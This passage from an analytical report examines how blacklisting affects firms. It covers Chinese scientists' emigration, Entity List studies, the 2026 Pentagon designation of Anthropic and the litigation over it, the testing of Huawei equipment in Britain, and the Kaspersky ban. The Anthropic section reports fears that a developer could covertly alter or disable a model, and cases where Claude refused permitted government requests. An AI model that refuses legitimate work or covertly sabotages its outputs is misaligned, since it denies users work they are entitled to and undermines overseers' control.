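Flynn and colleagues found much larger effects inside the United States. Ethnically Chinese researchers there became 8–11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and many went to other English-speaking countries. Many of these changes began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative, so the Initiative may not explain everything that happened after 2018. The changes also affected people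 with no professional ties to China, which suggests that perceived hostility mattered more than any particular rule.

Fear led many more scientists to consider leaving than to leave. In a survey of more than 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% avoided applying for federal grants, according to Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy. In *Coming Home*, Kim puts departures at 2,621 in 2021, up from about 900 in 2010. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because Chinese universities were getting better and richer. Departures continued after the Justice Department ended the China Initiative in 2022. At least 85 scientists and engineers left jobs in the United States for full-time posts at Chinese research institutions between early 2024 and late 2025.

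A blacklisting could scare off a firm's research partners in a similar way. University scientists might stop writing papers with its staff even where the law allowed it, just as suppliers drop customers they could legally keep. The effect on the firm's own employees would probably differ from the effect on ethnically Chinese scientists in America, because employees can more easily escape suspicion of their employer by resigning.

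### What career and patent records show

No study appears to have followed individual employees of Entity List firms before and after a listing. Such a study could show whether the best researchers left first and where they went. Two research teams have come fairly close.

In *Sputnik Moments*, Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2025) used career profiles from LinkedIn and other sources to identify about 22,000 people who moved from large, innovative American companies to Chinese organisations. The flow of inventors grew in the early 2010s and dropped sharply late in the decade, when the United States was blacklisting more Chinese firms. The organisations that hired these people were also less likely to be on the Entity List. Job-seekers may have avoided blacklisted firms, but the list contains many military suppliers that may never have recruited from American companies, and the comparison doesn't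 separate hiring before a listing from hiring after it.

Such recruits probably account for little of China's recent progress. From 2015 to 2023, only 1.5% of China's "breakthrough" patents in militarily important technologies had an inventor who had ever worked at one of these American companies. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition that includes American training, and still found such inventors on fewer than one in ten Chinese patents in these fields. But patents can miss important knowledge. An engineer who learned at an American plant how to get more working chips from each wafer might never file one.

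Cao and colleagues have the most relevant patent data on blacklisted firms. In the 2024 version of their paper, the number of US-based inventors per patent fell after a listing at firms that had worked with such inventors before, but rose at firms that had not. The rise may mean little, because a firm that starts with no US-based inventors can't lose any. The data also cover only people named on patents, so an inventor who disappears from a firm's patents may have resigned, moved into management or had an unproductive year.

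### What decides whether staff stay

Staff are more likely to leave if they have good alternatives, as Chinese AI engineers do. One robotics start-up advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, offered its AI team special stock options to keep them. Semafor also reports that Beijing is restricting foreign travel by AI officials at Alibaba and DeepSeek. Such restrictions can make it harder for researchers to leave China, but they don't stop anyone from joining a Chinese competitor and may make the affected companies less attractive to work for.

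Nationality rules can force staff to leave even if they like their jobs. Americans at YMTC had to go unless they obtained a licence or gave up their American status. A firm that depends on a few foreign specialists is therefore more vulnerable than you would expect from its total headcount.

Staff may also respond according to whether they think the exclusion is deserved, but nobody seems to have measured this at a blacklisted firm. The other cases suggest that people turn away from whichever side they blame. Most of the court cases the Justice Department brought against scientists of Chinese descent ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to Physics World, and many of these scientists considered leaving the United States. Some Russians who opposed the invasion, and so had reason to blame their own government, left Russia. Huawei's recruit blamed neither his employer nor his government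 for the sanctions, so he had no such reason to avoid the company.

Researchers at a frontier AI developer can usually find another well-paid job quickly, so their opinion of the exclusion probably affects whether they stay more than it would at a firm whose staff have few alternatives. Those who agree with the government can easily leave, while those who think it is wrong may turn down better offers to stay. A foreign researcher whom the law bars from the firm's models may have to leave whatever their opinion.

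## The two US actions against Anthropic in 2026

The United States acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which excludes its Claude models from military work, and part of that exclusion is still in force. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of the models, but lifted the order in under three weeks. The designation is a form of demand denial, and the June order was partly input denial.

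### The demand for "any lawful use"

Before the dispute, the Pentagon seemed satisfied with Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

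Anthropic gave military users looser terms than ordinary customers. Military users could, for example, use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

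Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic said it prohibited the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons because current models were too unreliable, and using them this way could endanger American troops and civilians. It prohibited mass domestic surveillance because it considered this a violation of fundamental rights. In emails to the Pentagon, the company added that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to use Claude only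 lawfully would not protect Americans from that surveillance.

The Pentagon's main concern was who decides how the military uses a supplier's technology. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a supporter of the designation makes a more practical argument. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

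Both arguments are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy AI from someone else, which it was free to do. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The court cases are about what the government did beyond switching suppliers.

### What officials posted and what the law covered

On 27 February, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

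Taken literally, Hegseth's post could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing military sales. Amazon and Google both work for the Pentagon and rent computing power to Anthropic, so a ban on all commercial activity would have cut the company off from the machines it uses to train and run Claude.

The formal decisions were narrower. On 3 March, Hegseth made two determinations under different laws. The first was under Section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces, which lets him exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. It gives him no power over other agencies or a contractor's unrelated business. The second was under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. This determination excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors'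 work for the department. Anthropic received notice of the designations on 4 March but didn't get one of the underlying determinations until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026).

| Measure | What it covered | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Use of Claude by every federal agency | Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | All business between Anthropic and companies that work with the military | Lin found it unlawful |
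| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Purchases for national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under the 2018 law, 3 March | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it | A federal appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defence companies. Lin dates the order to 5 March and the appeals court dates it to 6 March, so the deadline fell at the start of September. The removal was apparently unfinished in late September, when *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude.

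Civilian agencies acted without waiting for formal papers. On the day of the posts, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury, the State Department and others followed within days. Lin found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products, although neither supply chain law gave Hegseth authority over those agencies.

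Companies reacted differently, as O'Brien and Toropin reported. Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons, said it would follow the directions of the president and the Pentagon and look for other AI suppliers. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Both choices made commercial sense. Lockheed depends on military orders and expected little disruption from losing Claude, so it had almost nothing to gain from testing the ban's limits. Microsoft has many more customers outside defence.

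### Could Anthropic have disabled Claude during a war?

The Pentagon's security case rests largely on a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, finished on 2 March. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's statements to the press, which he called increasingly hostile, and its insistence on limits beyond those set by law.

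An Anthropic executive had added to his distrust by questioning a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the contractor was the software company Palantir, and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to its tools being used in the operation.

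Anthropic presented evidence that it could not do what Michael feared. Once it delivers a model to the military, it cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model does not change on its own. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government did not rebut this evidence. Lin wrote that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

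The appeals court's majority reasonably answered that Anthropic doesn't need a remote switch to stop Claude from doing something. The military can't use the same version of Claude forever, and Anthropic can train the next one to refuse. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges also noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked.

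Lin describes one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals like these are a nuisance, but they are visible, so the Pentagon's testers could find many of them before relying on a new version.

The government told Lin that it feared a hidden change, which would be harder to catch, but she found no concrete reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Every other AI developer could also hide something in a model. At the hearing in May, two appeals judges stressed how unpredictable AI is, and one called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That unpredictability is a reason to be careful with all AI models, so it doesn't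 explain why the Pentagon should exclude Anthropic and buy from its competitors.

### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the 2018 law. Anthropic brought its other claims in Lin's court in California. On 26 March she temporarily blocked the two posts and the Section 3252 designation, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

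Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, which refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system.

The government's behaviour persuaded Lin that security was a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, officials were discussing how government agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's new model. By then, according to news reports that she cited, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

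The appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that this definition requires no bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. They accepted that Anthropic might restrict Claude with noble intentions, but considered only what the company does.

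Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. Because the same definition covers sabotage and malicious changes, she read "manipulate" to mean something similarly hostile and deceptive, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced restrictions in its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation.

The rulings can partly coexist because the two laws define the risk differently. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagree about the Constitution. Lin held that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting, while the majority thought a hearing afterwards was enough because the Pentagon needed to move quickly. Lin also thought the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, whereas the majority thought it was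 responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

The timing does little to settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier and tied it to the contract term, which supports the majority. But Anthropic's criticism was already in the news by then, and the company had imposed the same restrictions for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling it a security risk. Hegseth's post also attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. The refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but Lin's account better explains the attempt to stop unrelated companies from doing business with Anthropic.

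On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Former CIA director Leon Panetta has also urged the court to grant a rehearing (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

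The petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government may also appeal its loss in California, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected.

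### The June order on foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, while the designation cases were still in court, the government issued an export-control directive for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked at Anthropic. The directive arose from a dispute over the models' safeguards against harmful use.

Both models went offline for everyone, including Americans. The operator of an online service can block whole countries fairly easily, but usually doesn't know a user's citizenship. A French engineer working in Boston, for example, has an American internet address and probably an American bank card. Many people also use Claude through other companies' products, and Anthropic may know nothing about them.

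Switching the models off was the only way to be sure of complying with the order at once, because passport checks would have missed some foreign nationals. Suppose a model has 10 million users in the United States and 5% of them are foreign nationals. A check that correctly blocks 99% of those 500,000 people would still let 5,000 through, and each could put the company in breach of the order. Business customers would have faced a similar task, since a bank with access to Claude would have had to sort its own staff by nationality.

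The order stopped Anthropic's foreign researchers from running experiments on the two models or testing them for faults, and colleagues who still had access may have had to keep technical details from them. If the order exempted permanent residents, as the rules on deemed exports do, it mainly affected staff on temporary visas, whose right to stay in the country often depends on their job.

The order resembled the 2022 rule that made Americans leave Chinese chip plants, but it targeted an American company.

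The government lifted the order in under three weeks, after reaching an agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic needed 27 days to win even temporary relief from the two February posts, and the litigation over the designation has gone on for nine months.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It also expected to lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. The government did not rebut these figures, but a company asking a court for protection has an incentive to estimate high. The forecasts were also based on the posts and the designation all staying in force, which they did not.

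The losses that actually appear in the court record are much smaller.

| Evidence | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's forecast | Multiple billions of dollars in 2026 | Expected loss under the full ban |
| Pentagon agreement of July 2025 | Up to $200 million over two years | The most the Pentagon could have spent under it |
| Partner with a contract at the US Food and Drug Administration | Part or all of a multi-million-dollar annual contract | An actual switch to a competing model |
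| Worried business customers | More than 100 | Enquiries, which may not have led to cancellations |

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic forecast a loss of "multiple billions," which is at least 20 times as much if the phrase means $2 billion or more. Nearly all the damage Anthropic feared would therefore have come from other customers, mainly companies that worked for the government or worried that they might be targeted next.

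It is unclear how much of the $200 million Anthropic lost. The Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company after the designation. But government lawyers arguing against a permanent injunction in Lin's court said that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. The lawyers' account is probably more reliable, since they represented the agencies that held the contracts. Even so, a contract with a spending limit may bring in very little once officials have told staff to remove the product.

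Contractors outside defence began to leave too. The partner that dropped Claude did so for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. Trade groups for government contractors reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members had no clear guidance on what to do with work that already included Claude's output. This overcompliance started within weeks, before Lin's first order.

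Her order sharply limited the ban but left the designation under the 2018 law in place. In April the appeals court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The judges described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk. That description fits the remaining designation fairly well, since the designation covers only work for the Pentagon, but it would have fit Hegseth's boycott poorly.

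Even the narrower designation may drive away more business than it legally covers. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that does some work for the Pentagon may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove that nobody used it on a military project.

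Claude became more popular with consumers, however. Anthropic said in early March that more than a million people were signing up each day, and Claude became the most popular AI app in Apple's app store in more than 20 countries. O'Brien and Toropin attribute this to people siding with the company. But most people use such apps for free, and it would take many subscribers to replace the revenue from one large business customer.

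The June order probably cost less in direct sales. Three weeks is about 6% of a year, so Anthropic could have lost at most about that share of the two models' annual revenue, and less if customers used its older models in the meantime. The lasting harm may come from customers having seen two models disappear overnight. A business that builds a product on Claude now has a good reason to keep a second supplier ready.

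### Investors and staff

Investors contacted Anthropic with concerns after the February posts, but the company's valuation later rose. Government lawyers cited the increase to argue that Anthropic had not suffered lasting harm. Lin replied that the company had done well while her order blocked most of the ban, so its success was weak evidence of what would happen without that protection.

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. It had lost its case in the appeals court only a month earlier, so the remaining designation evidently did not bar it from the stock market. The filing's cover pages leave the price and number of shares blank, so they don't show how much investors might lower their valuation of the company. Risk factors in such filings are also a poor guide to damage, because companies protect themselves from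 lawsuits by listing almost everything that could go wrong.

New shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic settle with the Pentagon. A company owned by its founders will hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Investors who dislike the loss of military business can sell their shares or refuse to buy any, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but they can't easily replace its leaders.

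Nobody seems to have published figures on whether either action changed hiring or resignations at Anthropic. The best indirect evidence is that employees of OpenAI and Google, its main competitors, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. In Lin's court, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Researchers with this view might be more willing to join Anthropic after the designation. But people who sign court briefs have unusually strong opinions, and supporting a competitor is much easier than going to work for it.

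The June order may have had the opposite effect on foreign researchers. Even if they sympathized with Anthropic, they had just seen the government cut off their access to the company's models without warning. Other American AI companies may not have looked much safer, since the government could restrict their models too, so some researchers may have become more interested in jobs outside the United States.

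### Why fast growth doesn't prove that the damage was small

Fortune reported in May 2026 that Anthropic "grew 80-fold in a single quarter" early that year. This is presumably an annualized rate, which would mean that the company roughly tripled in three months. That growth alone does not show that the Pentagon's ban had little effect.

But a company can grow quickly and still lose a lot of revenue to a ban. As an invented example, suppose a booming market would have raised its revenue from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year, but the ban cost it $3 billion of that. It would still report $37 billion, almost four times the previous year's revenue, and its accounts would not show the missing $3 billion.

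Anthropic also grew under a much weaker ban than the one officials had announced. Lin blocked Hegseth's boycott less than four weeks after it took effect, which was too little time for most large companies to replace an AI supplier. Anthropic's growth after March therefore shows how a company does when it loses the Pentagon's business but keeps nearly all its other customers.

A shortage of computing power may also have hidden some of the damage. According to the same Fortune report, Anthropic was renting a data centre from Elon Musk to cope with its growth. A company short of computing power can give a lost customer's capacity to another customer who is waiting for it, so its revenue barely falls. The loss would appear later, once the company had enough computing power to serve everyone.

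The usual remedy is to compare Anthropic with a similar company that the government did not blacklist, but the only close matches are its competitors. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems within hours of the February posts. If a customer worth $100 million moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the gap between the two would widen by $200 million, and a difference-in-differences estimate would be twice the true loss. The surge in consumer sign-ups would lower the estimate, because some of the new users left a competitor's app for Claude.

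Defence contractors had much more reason to drop Claude than similar companies with no government business, so a researcher with Anthropic's sales records could get better evidence by comparing how each group's spending changed after February. That comparison would remove the effect of the boom, but it would miss any damage to Anthropic's reputation that affected both groups equally.

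## What exclusion does to security and safety work

A blacklisted company can win back its sales and still find it harder to make its products safe. Money pays for security engineers and test computers, but safety work also depends on information that money doesn't buy. Companies learn about new attacks by warning each other, and governments know things that private testers don't, such as which details would really help someone build a nuclear weapon.

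Input denial and demand denial damage these parts in different ways.

| Part of safety capacity | How input denial cuts it | How demand denial cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The firm can't build some products, so its sales fall | Customers leave |
| Staff | Nationality rules keep some researchers away from the technology they test | The firm has less to spend on pay |
| Computing power | The firm can't buy or rent enough chips to run tests | The firm has less to spend on computing |
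| Shared threat information | Security forums and suppliers stop sending technical details | Fewer users' machines report attacks |
| Outside testers | Testers can't lawfully receive equipment, designs or tools | Customers stop submitting products for testing |
| Government expertise | Officials stop sharing what they know | Agencies that have dropped a product have less reason to test it |

The best evidence comes from Huawei, because British testers were already inspecting its products when the United States blacklisted it.

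### What British testers found in Huawei's equipment

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. British phone companies were building Huawei equipment into their networks, and the government wanted the equipment checked for weaknesses by people it trusted. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff had to pass the same vetting as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, decided which products the staff examined. A board of officials, phone companies and a Huawei executive oversaw the work and published a report each year.

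Huawei's engineering was poor before the listing. In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board found "no material progress" on problems it had described a year earlier. The listing could have made those defects harder to find and fix, though it can't have caused them.

The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and tested 42 products that year. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. Testers found default passwords, weak encryption and programming errors that could let an attacker shut equipment down. Britain's four mobile operators were running five versions of the same 5G base station, and the testers had to examine each one. Faults in some broadband equipment were so serious that operators had to take emergency measures. Huawei fixed them but introduced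 another major fault, and the NCSC made the company rewrite the code.

The NCSC blamed these faults on bad engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted them, although a hostile state or a criminal could have exploited them. The testers reported many more vulnerabilities in 2019 than in 2018, but the NCSC attributed the increase to better testing and a few badly written components, not to a further decline in quality.

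The testers also had to confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei could otherwise have shown them one program and installed another. By the end of 2019 they had confirmed a match for eight versions of Huawei's software. Such checks work only if the manufacturer can lawfully hand over its source code, designs and equipment.

### Why US sanctions made the equipment harder to check

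The May 2019 listing did limited damage to the centre at first. Because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, it was on the Entity List too, which delayed or blocked some purchases of testing tools. The testers still kept to their schedule. Huawei had stockpiled parts, and the US rules did not cover many others because they contained too little American technology.

An existing problem with outdated software got worse. Much of Huawei's equipment in Britain ran on an old operating system whose maker, another company, was ending normal support. Huawei was moving this equipment to its own operating system, but by December 2019 it and the phone companies had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards. The oversight board thought the listing had probably restricted Huawei's access to support for the old system. The NCSC also found Huawei's plans for maintaining the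 new system unsustainable.

The May 2020 rule, which extended US controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, did much more damage. In a July 2020 analysis, the NCSC concluded that Huawei could no longer send affected equipment, designs or compiled software to the centre in Banbury. Britain, which also distrusted Huawei, could therefore no longer inspect those products there.

A new legal owner for the centre could solve this problem, but not the problem of redesigned products. Huawei had said it would not break US law, and the NCSC did not expect the US to ease its restrictions. Huawei therefore had to either put other companies' general-purpose processors into its equipment or make chips with almost no American technology.

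Engineers normally choose a processor at the start of a design, and the NCSC considered it very risky to fit a new one into an old product. Huawei's record gave the NCSC no confidence that the company could do this securely. Making chips without American technology would be harder still, since Huawei or its partners would first have to recreate design software and factory machines that had taken others decades to develop. Those new tools could introduce faults into the chips. A mistake in the software that lays out a chip, for example, may not show up in a review of the original design. Testers would have to examine the tools as well as the equipment, and the NCSC warned that they might never gain enough confidence in either.

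The centre's testers were also short of time. The NCSC wanted them to test every relevant product at least once every two years. At 42 tests a year, they could cover 84 products in that period. If each redesigned product took 50% longer to test (a hypothetical figure), they could cover only 56. The centre could not easily hire more testers, because other employers wanted the same security specialists.

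The NCSC advised phone companies not to install the redesigned 5G equipment, and the government ordered them to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. But the NCSC did not recommend immediately excluding Huawei from fibre broadband, because Britain had only one other established equipment supplier and depending on a single company seemed more dangerous than using Huawei for a few more years. It also opposed removing existing equipment quickly, because operators would have had almost no capacity left to deal with other threats.

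If Washington imposed a denial order on Huawei, as it had on ZTE, the company might also be unable to repair equipment it had already sold. The NCSC therefore recommended that Britain develop its own ability to maintain Huawei equipment.

Much of this analysis was a forecast, and the NCSC made it while Washington was pressing Britain to exclude Huawei. But the NCSC does not seem to have been looking for an excuse to exclude the company. Six months earlier, it had considered the effects of the 2019 listing and judged the risks manageable. It changed its advice because of the May 2020 rule.

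### What happened to testing in 2020

The centre tested 24 products in 2020, 43% fewer than the year before. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) attributes the disruption mainly to Covid-19, since staff could do their core work only inside a secure building. It also attributes some lost productivity to the listing, but does not estimate how much. The centre began and ended the year with 39 staff, so the listing had not driven its experts away.

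On 1 November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company that Huawei still owned indirectly but that was not on the Entity List. The oversight board called this the only way to keep the centre going. Some of the damage that a blacklist does to safety testing is therefore avoidable, if the government that wants the testing notices the problem and the blacklisting government tolerates the solution.

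Huawei also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of the company's engineering.

The NCSC's main prediction, that redesigned equipment would be harder to secure and test, has never been properly tested in Britain because operators stopped buying most of that equipment. The board expected them to submit far fewer new products for testing. The US had first made the testers' work harder by restricting what Huawei could buy, and Britain then removed much of that work by restricting what operators could buy from Huawei. Huawei kept selling networks in other countries, many of which had no comparable laboratory.

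### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

Huawei also lost access to warnings from other companies. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), whose members tell each other about attacks and vulnerabilities, had 492 teams in 92 countries in 2019. It suspended Huawei that year after taking legal advice on US export rules, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. Huawei could no longer join the discussion groups in which members describe new threats, or use an automated system for sharing information about malicious software.

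FIRST said publicly that it regretted suspending Huawei and that people who respond to attacks should be able to work together despite sanctions. BIS's temporary licence of May 2019 still allowed people to tell Huawei about vulnerabilities, but only in things that Huawei owned or controlled, and FIRST's members also discuss attacks on other companies' products. Suspending Huawei, one of 492 teams, was much simpler than keeping it as a member and checking which messages contained controlled technical information and whether the licence covered them.

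A directory kept by TF-CSIRT, a European network of security teams, dates the end of Huawei's membership to 2 September 2019 and still listed the company as a non-member in November 2025. Huawei also became a candidate for TF-CSIRT's own accreditation in 2020 and again in 2023, but neither attempt succeeded. The directory gives no reasons.

Security agencies from the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia sponsored Huawei to join another network, OIC-CERT, according to Gulf News' *Chinese telecom giants's name was sponsored by UAE and Malaysia entities*. OIC-CERT links response teams in the member states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. It is probably only a partial substitute for FIRST, whose board included people from Cisco, Siemens and Juniper Networks. Those companies' equipment often runs alongside Huawei's, so an attack on one company may be an early warning for the others.

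FIRST's members lost out too, because they no longer heard through the forum from Huawei, one of the world's largest makers of network equipment. Nobody seems to have measured whether Huawei took longer to fix vulnerabilities as a result. The British reports can't show whether it did, because the centre in Banbury sent its findings directly to Huawei's headquarters.

### Why BIS kept only one of its security exemptions

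The temporary licence was cumbersome because BIS required anyone who relied on it to first write a certification statement and keep it on file. BIS then extended the licence for short periods, so phone companies could never be sure for long that they would keep receiving support.

In 2020, BIS asked the public whether to keep the licence. All 13 companies and trade associations that replied wanted to keep it, according to BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). One warned that cutting off updates for millions of Huawei devices would create "an enormous gap in security". Another said that finding a vulnerability and writing, testing and releasing a patch required several companies, including Huawei, to cooperate. A trade association of rural phone companies reported that up to a quarter of its industry's carriers used Huawei equipment, so some of the people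 at risk were Americans. The other 12 replies, from individuals and anonymous writers, were hostile to Huawei and mostly wanted BIS to end the licence immediately.

In August 2020, BIS made the exemption for security research and vulnerability disclosure permanent, but ended the exemptions for supporting existing networks and devices. An American engineer can therefore warn Huawei about a security flaw in one of its phones, but may need a licence to supply the software that fixes it.

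It is unclear how many devices went unpatched as a result. Huawei could still write its own patches, and anyone can use the security fixes for the basic Android system because Google publishes them. Phones and network equipment that contained American companies' proprietary code were more exposed. BIS reasoned that users had had more than a year to replace their Huawei equipment, and that indefinite support would give them less reason to do so. This is a trade-off, because letting a distrusted product receive patches makes it safer to keep but also leaves more of it in use.

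### What the Kaspersky ban did to users and threat research

A ban on security software can harm users faster than a ban on other software, because security software becomes less useful every day it goes without updates. Antivirus programs recognize many threats from a list of known malicious files, and criminals constantly write new malware.

The United States banned Kaspersky's products from federal agencies in 2017 and from the whole American market in June 2024. BIS's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition* stopped new sales on 20 July and updates on 29 September. BIS argued that Russia could force Kaspersky to hand over customers' data, install malicious software or withhold important updates. The ban itself cut off updates, so BIS gave customers about three months to switch to other products. BIS said in a press release that anyone who kept using Kaspersky after that would bear the risk themselves.

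Kaspersky transferred about a million American customers to UltraAV, an antivirus program from the American company Pango, according to an Axios report cited in Neowin's *Kaspersky users suddenly finding "UltraAV" automatically installed on their PC, here's why*. In September 2024 an update removed Kaspersky from customers' Windows computers and installed UltraAV. Many customers said nobody had asked them, and some wanted to know how to remove the new program, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky's US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent*. Kaspersky defended the update as a way to avoid a gap in protection, The Hacker News (2024) reported.

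The automatic switch probably protected people who would have ignored every email about the ban. But Windows has its own antivirus program, which normally turns on when no other is running, so many of these customers would have had basic protection anyway. Kaspersky also showed that it could replace software on a million people's machines without asking them, which was the kind of power BIS was worried about. Any antivirus company has much the same power, but BIS objected that Russia could tell Kaspersky how to use it.

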